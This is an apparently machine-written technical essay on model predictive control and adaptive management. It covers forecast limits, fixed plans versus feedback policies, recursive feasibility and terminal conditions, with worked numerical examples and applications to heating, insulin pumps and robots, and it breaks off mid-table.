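# Adaptive management and receding-horizon replanning as responses to limited foresight

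## Fixed plans, feedback policies and how fast forecasts fail

Receding-horizon control and adaptive management are two methods for acting on a system that nobody can forecast far ahead. Engineers use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), to run chemical plants and other machinery. Ecologists and resource agencies use adaptive management to decide, for example, how much hunting or fishing to allow. In both, the planner measures the system, plans with a model of it, acts, and soon measures and plans again. The older and simpler alternative is to plan once and carry the plan out. Whether replanning or a fixed plan does better depends largely on how fast forecasts of the system go wrong, which one can estimate for many systems.

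### The basic terms

A vegetable garden in summer can illustrate the terms used here. Its *state* is the facts about it at one moment that matter for what happens next, mainly how wet the soil is and how big the plants are. Last week's rain matters only through the water it left behind. A *disturbance* is an influence that the gardener neither chose nor foresaw, such as a thunderstorm. A *fixed plan*, or trajectory, is a sequence of actions chosen in advance, together with the course of events it should produce. A gardener who leaves for a fortnight and sets a timer to give ten litres every second evening has a fixed plan. A *feedback policy* ("policy" for short) is a rule that gives the action for each state or record of measurements. A neighbour who feels the soil each evening and waters if it is dry is following a feedback policy. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a planner looks each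 time. A gardener who reads the three-day weather forecast before deciding on tonight's water has a horizon of three days.

Control theorists call the timer's decisions open-loop and the neighbour's closed-loop. In closed-loop problems, decisions are functions of information (Carpentier 2015, *Dual Effect in Stochastic Optimization*). One can write out the neighbour's rule beforehand but not the waterings themselves, since they depend on soil that nobody has touched yet.

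A watering timer works well enough in most gardens because its mistakes fade. Soil that gets too much water on Monday has drained by Friday. In systems that amplify mistakes, a fixed plan is useful only for a short time.

### Why forecasts fail

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and for which "nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in Motter and Campbell, *Chaos at fifty*, 2013). Real forecasters start from measurements that contain errors. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Edward Lorenz examined how such errors affect forecasts of systems like the atmosphere. He studied equations with no randomness, including a set of three that describe a fluid heated from below. He showed that when the motion never settles into a repeating pattern, two starting states too close for any instrument to tell apart can end up far from each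 other.

How long a forecast lasts under these conditions is a short calculation, which Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, set out. Call the error in the first measurement δ, and let errors grow at rate λ, so that after time t the error is δ·e^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

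T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

The useful life of the forecast, T, grows only with the logarithm of the first measurement's precision. Making that measurement ten times more precise adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. Adding the same amount again requires a measurement a hundred times more precise than the original. Boffetta and colleagues therefore treat λ as basically determining T, and describe the influence of δ and Δ as very weak.

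*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) repeats the rule of thumb that meaningful prediction ends after two or three Lyapunov times, where a Lyapunov time is 1/λ. Over that span an error grows by a factor of 7 to 20, so the rule assumes that users can tolerate that much growth in their initial error. This assumption is reasonable for many instruments but need not hold for all of them.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much further ahead weather could be forecast from more accurate starting data. The study used the European forecasting centre's operational model to make ten slightly different runs from each of six start dates, first with realistic errors in the starting state and then with errors a tenth as large. Useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead at the time, up from 7 days three decades earlier, and the tenfold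 improvement added up to 5 days. In the formula, a gain of 5 days per factor of ten means that errors double about every day and a half. In one test case, a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, the main forecast made 15 days ahead missed the cold, and a run from an almost identical starting state put extreme cold over the United States and mild weather over northern Europe.

Žagar and Szunyogh questioned these methods, and the *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) states that the five-day gain assumes a nearly perfect model. The formula may also be too generous for the atmosphere. It gives another 5 days for every further tenfold reduction in initial error, without limit. But the Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of infinitesimally small errors over very long times, and in later work Lorenz argued that errors at small scales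 double faster than errors at large ones. If so, each reduction adds less time than the last, and there is a limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach, however good the instruments.

Researchers disagree about where that ceiling lies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until the forecasts matched what had happened. With those starting states, the model kept some skill for 33 days. Finding them required knowing the outcome, however, and it is unclear whether anyone could find them in real time. The corrections also helped GraphCast much more than a second model, Pangu-Weather. They cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86%, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error peaked at 21%, on day four.

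Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a reason for caution about all such experiments. The machine-learning weather models they tested lack the very fast growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models, and they attribute this to training data that omit small, fast motions. When they ran Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, something like that fast growth appeared, and the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. A model that omits the fastest-growing errors can therefore forecast large weather patterns very well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is. The dispute changes little for someone who has to act on a forecast, since 9.3 days is close to the ten that Zhang and colleagues reported.

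Forecasts also fail for reasons other than bad measurements. Boffetta and colleagues point out that nobody knows the laws of a real system completely and that no model resolves all of its detail. It is hard to tell from a missed forecast alone which cause was responsible. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim corrected GraphCast's starting state in one set of runs and its internal weights in another, and the forecasts improved by similar amounts. To begin separating errors in the starting state from errors in the model, they had to add a second model and keep a change to the starting state only when it improved both models' forecasts.

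### The same system under a plan and under a policy

A system with one number for its state is enough to compare planning once with planning again. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, u the action, and w a disturbance, in the letters that Mayne (2015) gives as the usual ones in control engineering. At each step

x(next) = 1.2x + u + w,

where w is random, averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from one step to the next. Left alone, any distance from the target grows by 20% a step.

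Without the disturbance, the error grows at a rate λ of ln(1.2), or about 0.182 per step. A first measurement ten times more accurate therefore delays reaching any given error by 2.303/0.182, or about 12.6 steps. For example, an error of 1 grows to 10 in about 12.6 steps, while an error of 0.1 takes about 25.

With the disturbance on, even that gain mostly disappears. An error of standard deviation 1 in the first measurement adds exactly as much uncertainty to the forecast as one extra disturbance a step earlier. If the user can tolerate a spread of 10, removing that error keeps the forecast usable for 10 steps instead of 9.

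Now suppose that x starts at 10, that the planner knows this exactly, and that the aim is to keep x near zero. The best fixed plan is u = −12 at the first step, which cancels 1.2 × 10, and u = 0 from then on, because the disturbances average zero and there is nothing further to cancel in advance. What the plan cannot do is respond to the disturbances that arrive. The one in the first step is 1.2^19, or 32, times its original size by step 20. Since the disturbances are independent their variances add, and after 20 steps the variance of x is

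1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44^19 = (1.44^20 − 1)/0.44 ≈ 3,338.

The square root is about 58. No other list of actions fixed in advance would reduce it, because such a list changes the average of x but not its spread.

The policy u = −1.2x starts with the same action, −12, and at every later step it cancels the 1.2x term, whatever x has become. Substituting it into the equation gives x(next) = 1.2x − 1.2x + w = w, so the standard deviation of x is 1 after every step.

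| Steps after the start | Standard deviation of x, fixed plan | Standard deviation of x, policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 57.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 358 | 1.0 |

The comparison favors the policy by assuming a prompt, exact measurement at every step and no limit on how strongly it can act. Measurement errors do limited damage, however. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread of x under the policy rises from 1 to 1.17 and stays there, because the next measurement replaces the faulty one. Mistakes in the model also do limited damage under the policy. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.3 but the planner assumes 1.2. The fixed plan's opening action then leaves 1 unit uncorrected, which grows to about 146 by step 20, on top of the random spread. Under the policy, the system becomes x(next) = 0.1x + w, and the spread is 1.005.

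Measuring takes resources, however, and when it takes a lot, a planner may do better to take several actions between measurements. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* treats this trade-off formally. In the example, measuring every fifth step lets the spread climb to 3.4 before each measurement, which may be acceptable, while measuring every twentieth step lets it climb to 58.

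The policy makes the range of x predictable, but it doesn't make the system easier to forecast in detail. Today's best guess for x at step 20 is zero, and if the disturbances are symmetric, x is equally likely to fall above or below zero. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, x will lie between about −2 and 2 in 95 cases out of 100, at step 20 or at step 200. Under the fixed plan, the matching range at step 20 is −113 to 113, and it keeps widening.

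Similarly, Lorenz could not say where a trajectory of his equations would be in the distant future, but he could show that it would stay inside a bounded region, and he remarked that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly when the details do not. Friction and heat loss keep the trajectories in his equations bounded, but in the example system only the policy does this, so a forecast of the range holds only as long as somebody keeps measuring and acting. Control engineers build such ranges into their planning. The standard textbook, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), *Model Predictive Control*, handles disturbances with "tubes", bundles of possible trajectories that replace a single expected one.

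### What a reviewer approves

Engineering and ecology each developed a practice based on repeated measurement. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the engineers' version to a 1963 paper by Propoĭ. The method had little effect until the 1970s, when it succeeded in chemical plants, whose processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to replan in time. In ecology, Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, finds an early form of the practice in fisheries work from 1957 and the name in publications from 1978. He lists four kinds of uncertainty that managers face, and each has a counterpart in the example system. Environmental variation is w. Partial observability is error in measuring x. Partial controllability is the gap between the u that a manager orders and the u that happens, as when a manager can set a harvest rate only through regulation.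 Structural uncertainty, not knowing which of several models of the system is right, would be doubt about the number 1.2. Adaptive management gives special weight to structural uncertainty and uses monitoring to correct the model as well as the action.

Both practices are awkward for anyone who must approve plans. Suppose that the planner of the example system needs a reviewer's approval before acting. With x at 10, the planner submits a list of twenty actions, −12 followed by nineteen zeros, and a forecast that x will stay at zero. Once the reviewer approves, the planner takes the first action and measures again, as in Grüne's basic scheme, where the controller applies only the first element of each planned sequence and then solves the problem again. From the second step on, the actions respond to the disturbances and have a standard deviation of 1.2, so almost none of them is the zero that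 the reviewer approved.

The nineteen zeros were the planner's best forecast of its own actions given what it knew on the first day, not a commitment, so revising them was not a failure. But if the planner will revise its actions, it is unclear what a reviewer approves by approving the plan. People who review the plans of AI agents face this problem whenever an agent replans as it works. A reviewer who compares the actions with the approved list will count nineteen departures in twenty steps. If the reviewer instead approved the rule u = −1.2x and can see the measurements, they can check every action exactly and will find no departures.

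## How receding-horizon control works

The rule u = −1.2x is simple partly because the example system has no limits on how strongly the planner can act. Real valves, heaters and motors do have limits, and near them the best action is no longer a fixed multiple of the state. In receding-horizon control, the planner includes these limits in the problem it solves at every step.

### One pass through the loop

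The planner starts by measuring the state. Instruments rarely read all of it, so the planner often has to estimate the rest from the readings it has, which Grüne counts among the method's disadvantages. Next, the planner looks for the sequence of N actions, u(0) to u(N−1), that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

The sequence must also satisfy these conditions, where ∈ means "lies in":

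x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), u(j) ∈ U and x(j) ∈ X for every step j from 0 to N−1, and x(N) ∈ X₀.

Here x(0) is the state just measured and N is the horizon. The stage cost ℓ is the penalty for spending one step in state x while taking action u. For a heated house, it might be the hour's electricity bill plus an amount for each degree between the actual temperature and the one the occupants want. The function f is the model, which gives the next state from the present state and action. U contains the actions the equipment can carry out, and X contains the states the planner will accept, such as pressures below a vessel's rating. The terminal cost F and the terminal condition X₀ stand in for everything that happens after step N.

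The basic version of the method omits the disturbance w and plans as if there will be none. Grüne calls this version "nominal" because it assumes the mismatch between model and plant is small enough to neglect.

The solution is a list of N actions. The planner carries out the first, u(0), discards the rest, measures the new state and solves the problem again with the horizon moved one step forward. It has to plan the later actions because the best first action depends on what it can do afterwards. For example, to have a house at 20 °C by six in the morning, a planner deciding how much to heat at four has to work out how much the heat pump can add at five.

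### A shock and a new plan

The example system is again x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, but u must now lie between −1 and 1. The aim is to keep x near 0, so the stage cost and the terminal cost are both x². The system starts at x = 1, and N is 3.

Reaching zero in one step would take an action of −1.2, which is outside the limit. The best available first action is −1, which leaves x at 0.2. A second action of −0.24 cancels 1.2 × 0.2 and brings x to zero. The plan is therefore −1, −0.24, 0, with predicted states of 0.2, 0 and 0.

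The planner takes the first action, and a shock of +0.5 arrives during the step. The next measurement is 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.2. If the planner keeps to the old plan, the next action, −0.24, brings x to 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.24 = 0.6. The action after that is zero, so x grows to 0.72 and keeps growing by 20% a step while the action stays at zero. If the planner instead solves the problem again from 0.7, the first action is −0.84, which is within the limit and brings x back to 0.

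| Step | x as first predicted | x under the old plan | x with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The planner measured 0.7 and solved the same problem from there, without having to diagnose the shock or even detect that the old plan had failed. In *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) explain that each of these problems is open-loop, and that feedback arises only because the planner uses the first part of each solution and then optimizes again.

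### A policy that nobody writes down

Each run of the optimizer produces a trajectory. But if the model, costs and limits stay the same, the same state always leads to the same first action, so the repeated procedure is a feedback policy. If the planner also uses a weather forecast or a price list, the action depends on those too. In the lecture notes *Receding Horizon Control*, Keviczky (2006) distinguishes an explicit policy, whose formula is worked out in advance, from an implicit one, where a computer finds the action for the current state when it is needed.

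In the example, the explicit policy has three cases for a single action: −1.2x when x is between −0.83 and 0.83, −1 when x is higher, and +1 when x is lower. The number of cases rises very quickly with the size of the system. A table of industrial controllers in Rawlings, *MPC*, includes one with 603 outputs and 283 inputs. If each input can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, there are 3^283 combinations in a single step, a number with 136 digits. Most of these combinations would never occur, but nobody could list all the ones that might.

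Engineers therefore store the model, the objective and the constraints, and leave the policy implicit. Anyone can find out what the policy would do in a particular state by running the optimizer on that state. Learning what it would do in general is much harder, because each run gives the action for only one state.

### The predicted path and the path taken

The path taken can differ from the predicted one even with a perfect model and no disturbances, because the planner carries out only the first part of each plan before replanning.

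A small change to the example shows how. We remove the limit on u, make the stage cost x² + u² to penalize effort, drop the terminal cost and plan only two steps ahead. From x = 1, the best first action is −0.6, which brings x to 0.6. The second planned action is 0, because acting would add to the total cost within the horizon and the benefit would come only after the horizon ends. In this plan, x therefore goes from 1 to 0.6 and back up to 0.72. But at 0.6 the planner plans again and chooses −0.36, so x falls to 0.36, then to 0.22. The actual x keeps falling, even though in every plan it starts growing after one step.

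In this case the path taken is better than the predicted one, but Keviczky gives an example where it is worse. In a system with two state variables, again with a perfect model and no disturbances, replanning over a two-step horizon makes the state diverge, while a three-step horizon keeps it stable.

For a reviewer, the first predicted step is a much better test than the whole path, because the planner actually took the first planned action. Any difference between the first predicted state and the next measurement therefore comes from a disturbance, a model error or a measurement error.

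Planning as if there will be no disturbances is risky when the state is close to a limit. One remedy is to accept only plans that respect the limits under every disturbance up to a certain size, but this can be far too cautious if the plan is a fixed list of actions. Suppose that disturbances in the example can be as large as 0.5 in either direction, that x starts at 0 and that it must stay between −2 and 2. Under any fixed list of actions, the disturbances can move x by up to 0.5 after one step, 1.1 after two, 1.82 after three and 2.68 after four. No list of four actions can guarantee that x stays within the limits, so the planning problem has no solution if the plan must be such a list. Yet the policy u = −1.2x keeps x within 0.5 of zero forever and never needs an action larger than 0.6.

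The planner assumes that it cannot correct anything later, even though it will measure again after one step. Control engineers avoid this mistake with closed-loop prediction, which includes the later corrections in the plan. One version, min-max feedback MPC, chooses a separate action at each step for every sequence of disturbances that could have occurred by then, to make the worst outcome as good as possible. If it considers only the two extreme disturbances at each step, it needs one first action, two second actions, four third actions and so on. A ten-step plan then contains 1,023 actions instead of 10, and a twenty-step plan contains more than a million.

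A method that needs less computation is to fix the correction rule in advance, for example −1.2 times the distance from the planned path, and to optimize only the path. The planner then tightens the limits on the path to leave room for the corrections. This is the idea behind the "tubes" of possible trajectories in the standard textbook. A reviewer can then see the planned responses to surprises as well as the expected actions.

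### From refineries to a house in Indiana

Propoĭ described the method in a 1963 paper, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus set out the whole loop, including the use of only the first portion of each solution. Qin and Badgwell (2003) quote the textbook in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* and credit industry with making the method work on operating plants. The best-known control theory of the 1960s gave engineers a formula for the optimal rule, but it generally ignored limits, and a plant is often most profitable when it runs at several of its limits at once.

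Engineers at Shell Oil first used their own version of receding-horizon control in 1973, and Cutler and Ramaker presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control. Richalet and colleagues had described another version in 1976 and applied it to a refinery column, a steam generator and a PVC plant. They called their method heuristic because they could not express its control law as a transfer function, the usual kind of formula.

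According to the early reports, the refinery column earned an extra $150,000 a year and the PVC plant saved $220,000 a year in energy. Richalet and colleagues argued that the money comes from moving the target closer to a limit. They saw little value in steadier control by itself, but the target can be moved safely only if the plant no longer swings so widely around it. Suppliers of these systems had counted 4,542 applications by the 2003 survey, 1,985 of them in refining, according to Rawlings's table.

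Supplier counts show that companies bought the method, but a field test in an occupied house better measures how much it helped. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues used model predictive control to run the heat pump of a 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). Every hour, the controller used the indoor temperature and a weather forecast to plan the next 24 hours of heating, then sent the thermostat only the temperature planned for the next hour. Each plan aimed to minimize a combination of electricity cost, a charge for peak demand and a penalty for discomfort.

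MPC used 18.1% less heat pump energy than a thermostat that followed the occupants' settings, after a correction for the weather (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). Some of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 19.1 °C instead of 19.9 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues also corrected for indoor temperature, the saving was 11.3% (7.3% to 15.2%). A standard comfort formula predicted that 9.9% of people would be dissatisfied, up from 7.3% and just inside the usual limit of 10%.

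The test covered 23 days of MPC and 65 days of ordinary operation in one house, so it provides little evidence about other houses. An ordinary thermostat already measures and responds, so the test also did not compare feedback with a fixed plan. MPC mainly added the ability to look ahead. It used a rough model that described the house with four physical parameters and relied on a separate forecast of heat from sunlight, people and appliances. The team estimated that setting up the system in another house would take about nine working days, five of them on the controller.

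### Insulin pumps and robots

The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump for people with diabetes, uses an algorithm based on MPC. Every five minutes it predicts the wearer's glucose for the next 60 minutes and gives a tiny dose if one is needed, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*. In a 13-week randomized trial with 194 adults, users spent 61.2% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 43.8% for those who kept their non-automated pumps and glucose sensors. Renard, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*, followed 75 of the participants for another year, and those participants averaged 62.3% of the time in range.

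The extension had no control group, and some of its authors work for the manufacturer. However, *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (Stimson, Strachan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gain of 16 points among hospital patients in Edinburgh. In the trial, both groups had sensors and pumps, so the difference was largely in who adjusted the dose and how often, and few people would adjust it every five minutes, day and night.

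Many robots now run a similar loop without an optimizer. Boston Dynamics describes a neural network that controls its humanoid robot Atlas using camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. The network predicts 48 actions at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds. The robot generally carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network predicts again. RoboticsTomorrow's *AI-Powered Robot by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025) reports that in demonstrations in August 2025, researchers closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor while Atlas was working, so the robot had to adjust. According to Boston Dynamics (2026), the company unveiled a product version in January 2026, with the first deployments scheduled for that year.

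The network learned from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Both the network and an MPC controller have implicit policies, but a reviewer can inspect the problem the MPC controller solves by reading its stage cost and list of limits, which the network lacks.

Atlas could in principle replan after every action, since new images arrive 30 times a second. One reason not to is that successive plans may differ. *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains that a new plan may reflect new information, or the network may have picked a different way of doing the same task. Switching between plans in mid-movement can make the arm jerk dangerously. The company's earlier robots finished each sequence of actions and stood still while the network computed the next. Its newer method computes while the robot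 moves, treats the actions the robot will take in the meantime as fixed, and fills in the rest of the new plan to fit them.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested how often robots should replan, using one of Physical Intelligence's models. In one task, a robot arm had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. They compared two versions of the model, saved at different points in training. The earlier version did best when it replanned every 5 actions, succeeding in 71% of trials, while the later version did best when it replanned every 15, succeeding in 67%. The later version began every action sequence slowly. If it replanned too soon, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and never got past it.

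Pausing to compute also lowered the success rate. Robots that replanned every ten actions and stopped each time succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 60–75% for methods that computed during the movement. This difference is large, though small ones mean little with only 15 to 20 real-robot trials in each setting.

### Fixed intervals and error thresholds

The house controller replans every hour and the insulin pump every five minutes, whether or not anything unexpected has happened. A planner can instead replan only when the measured state differs from the predicted state by more than a set amount.

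Which is better depends on the kind of disturbance. Suppose the example system has no limit on u, and its only disturbance is a shock of 3.16, up or down at random, in one step out of ten on average. This gives w the same standard deviation of 1 as before. The table compares three replanning rules by the root-mean-square distance of x from zero.

| When the planner replans | Measurements per 100 steps | New plans per 100 steps | Distance of x from zero |
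|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Every tenth step | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| When the error exceeds 1 | 100 | about 10 | 1.0 |

The threshold does as well as replanning at every step, with about a tenth of the plans. It saves no measurements, however, because the planner must measure at every step to detect the error. A threshold is therefore attractive when planning takes a lot of effort and measuring takes little. A reviewer also has only ten changes of plan to examine instead of a hundred, and a recorded error explains each of the ten. Steady small disturbances reduce the advantage. If w follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the error exceeds 1 about a third of the time on the first step after a new plan.

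A threshold on the state can also miss reasons to replan that have not yet affected it. If the forecast for tonight turns colder, the house may need more heat this afternoon, but the indoor temperature will match the old plan until the cold arrives. A controller that replans every hour uses the new forecast within an hour.

Most systems in robotics still replan after a fixed, hand-chosen number of actions, as *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) notes. That paper proposes setting the number from the network's attention weights. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) trains a small additional network to choose it, and *PACE* (2026) has the robot replan at points where the planned movement slows. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot keeps to a plan as long as several candidate plans lead to similar predicted outcomes.

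Li and colleagues tested an adaptive rule that, like these rules, did not require an error to appear before replanning. The robot replanned sooner when the network's predicted actions were more uncertain, but the rule never beat the best fixed interval. Uncertainty could be high because two actions were equally good, in which case a new image would not help, and it could be low even when a cube was about to move away. Estimating it also took computing time, which delayed the next plan. This is evidence against using the network's own uncertainty to decide when to replan, but it doesn't show how well a threshold on the measured error would have done.

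## How far ahead a replanner must look

A planner that replans at every step can still reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists, even if its model is exact and nothing disturbs the system. This happens when each plan ends before the problems caused by its first action appear.

### Acceptable plans that lead into a trap

Without disturbances, the example system is x(next) = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Suppose the planner now receives a reward of x at every step, but x must never exceed 10. A reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction behaves roughly like this. It yields more when it runs hotter, but above a certain temperature the cooling can't keep up.

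The planner starts at x = 4 and looks one step ahead. Among the actions that keep the next x at 10 or below, it picks the one that makes x highest. The last column of the table gives the number of steps before x would pass 10 if the planner braked fully (u = −1) from then on.

| Step | x | Action chosen | Steps to failure under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +1 | never fails |
| 1 | 5.8 | +1 | 11 |
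| 2 | 7.96 | +0.448 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | none is acceptable | 1 |

At x = 10, even full braking gives 1.2 × 10 − 1 = 11. The point of no return was x = 5, where full braking gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5 and x stays there. Above 5, the distance from 5 grows by at least 20% a step, whatever the planner does. The first action therefore decided the outcome, but the planner didn't detect this until step 3. A reviewer who checked each plan against the limit would have approved three in a row before finding that no fourth plan could meet it.

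A longer horizon gives earlier warning. If the planner opens with +1 and then brakes fully, x is 5 + 0.8 × 1.2^10 = 9.95 after eleven steps and 10.94 after twelve. A planner with a horizon of 11 therefore accepts the opening +1, while one with a horizon of 12 rejects it.

But the twelve-step planner still fails. It looks for the highest path that stays within the limit for twelve steps, and that path begins by raising x to 5 + 5/1.2^11, or 5.67. Another twelve-step plan exists only if x is at most 5 + 5/1.2^12, or 5.56, so the planner is stuck after one step. With a horizon of 30, the planner moves to 5.025 when it needed to stay at or below 5.021. Each extra step of foresight cuts the overshoot by a sixth, but no finite horizon removes it.

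### Requiring each plan to end somewhere safe

A terminal condition fixes this by requiring every plan to end in X₀, a set of states from which the system can be kept within its limits forever. In the example, X₀ is every x up to 5. From x = 4, even a one-step planner now chooses +0.2, reaches 5 and stays there by braking fully. Without the condition, a thirty-step planner could not keep the system within its limits.

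Every state in X₀ must lie within the limits, and from each one some allowed action must lead to a state in X₀. Grüne calls such a set viable. The simplest viable set is a single state at which the system can rest, such as x = 0 with u = 0.

Recursive feasibility follows from these requirements. Suppose the planner has an acceptable plan, u(0) to u(N−1), that ends at a state x(N) in X₀. It takes u(0), and because the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1) as predicted. The planner now needs N actions starting from x(1). It already has N−1 of them, u(1) to u(N−1), which lead to x(N) through states it has already checked. Because x(N) is in X₀, some allowed action keeps the next state in X₀, and adding that action to the end completes the new plan. An acceptable plan at one step therefore guarantees one at every later step.

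The planner will usually find something better than this patched plan, which consists of the rest of the old plan plus the safe action. If the optimizer runs out of time, the planner can always use the patched plan. Köhler and colleagues note that most of the guarantees still hold when the planner uses an acceptable plan rather than the best one.

A terminal condition can also be too strict. If every three-step plan in the example had to end exactly at zero, the planner could start only from states within about 2.1 of zero, because it couldn't reach zero from farther away. With ten steps, the range widens to about 4.2. A larger X₀ lets the planner start from more states with the same horizon, but someone has to work out the set first. This is easy for one variable and often very hard for many.

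### Why the system settles

Staying within the limits doesn't guarantee that the system reaches its target. As Keviczky's two-step example showed, replanning can make the state diverge even with a perfect model. A terminal cost F prevents this if it satisfies one more requirement. For every state x in X₀, the safe action u must give

F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u).

In words, F must be large enough to pay for the next step, with enough left over to pay for everything after it.

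The proof uses the same patched plan. Let V(x) be the total cost of the best plan from x. Compared with the old plan, the patched plan saves the first stage cost, ℓ(x(0), u(0)), and the old terminal cost, F(x(N)). It adds one stage cost at the end and a new terminal cost. By the requirement on F, the two additions together are no larger than F(x(N)), so the patched plan costs at most V(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)). The best new plan costs no more than the patched one, and therefore

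V(x(1)) ≤ V(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)).

V falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost, and it can't fall below zero. If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, the costs must shrink toward zero, so x converges to the target. A technical condition, that V is small near the target, completes the proof of stability.

Adding up the inequality over all steps shows that the planner's actual total cost, over an unlimited time, is at most V(x(0)), the cost of its first plan. Grüne credits *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) with what is probably the first systematic treatment of the conditions for this proof.

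For the example system with stage cost x² + u², one suitable terminal cost is 2.44x². The action u = −1.2x brings x to zero at a stage cost of x² + 1.44x² = 2.44x², and later stage costs are zero. If u must stay between −1 and 1, this action is available only when x is within 0.83 of zero, so that range can serve as X₀.

### Results without terminal conditions

Many engineers leave out the terminal condition because it can be hard to construct and can require a long horizon. In *NMPC without terminal constraints*, Grüne describes a simulation in which 64 agents move as a swarm around three round obstacles without touching each other. The planner looked ahead six steps of 0.02 seconds each, with extra weight on the last step, and steered the whole swarm to its destination. A terminal condition would have needed either a safe set large enough to contain the obstacles or a much longer horizon.

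Grüne shows how long the horizon must be in such cases. His condition uses a number γ, chosen so that the best plan from any state, whatever its length, costs at most γ times the cheapest single step there. A small γ means that the planner can bring the system back quickly and cheaply. The system is certain to settle if

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1)).

For γ = 10 the horizon must be at least 23. Improving the formula requires further assumptions, because for any shorter horizon some system with the same γ fails to settle.

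In the example system with cost x² + u² and no limits, γ is about 1.95 and a horizon of 2 is enough. This agrees with the earlier example, where a two-step planner kept reducing x. Grüne also gives a bound on the cost. The table compares this bound with the actual cost, both as multiples of the lowest cost possible with unlimited foresight.

| Horizon | Guaranteed cost, at most | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
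| 2 | 10.7 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.002 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.0001 |

The guarantee is loose for short horizons because it has to cover every system with the same γ. γ is often hard to calculate, so engineers may use the formula mainly as a guide to designing the stage cost.

These results assume that an acceptable plan always exists, but in the trap it didn't. There are two ways to guarantee one without a terminal condition. The first works in systems where the set of states with an acceptable N-step plan stops shrinking once N is large enough. Grüne works this out for an object whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. If its acceleration can be at most 0.1, the set stops shrinking at 11 steps, so a planner with a horizon of 12 never gets trapped. In the trap, the set is every x up to 5 + 5/1.2^N, which keeps shrinking as N grows.

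The second way uses a stage cost that draws the system toward a resting state well inside the limits. A long enough horizon then keeps the system within the limits from any bounded set of starting states that can be brought back to rest. But Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, warn that the horizon needed may grow rapidly as the starting state nears the edge of the region from which the system can stay within the limits. In the example, the fastest return to zero takes 9 steps from x = 4 and 35 from x = 4.99, and no return is possible from x = 5. The trap's reward draws x toward that edge, so the second way can't help with the trap either.

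### How quickly longer forecasts lose their value

So far we have assumed a future without surprises. Now suppose that disturbances arrive and the planner can forecast the next few exactly. How much does each additional forecast help?

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, answer this for linear systems with quadratic costs. They compare a planner that knows the next k disturbances with one that knows all of them from the start, and call the difference in total cost dynamic regret. The benefit of one more forecast shrinks exponentially with the number the planner already has. For the example system with cost x² + u², independent disturbances of standard deviation 1 and no limits, their formula gives these averages:

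| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step | Excess over knowing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.952 | 1.546 |
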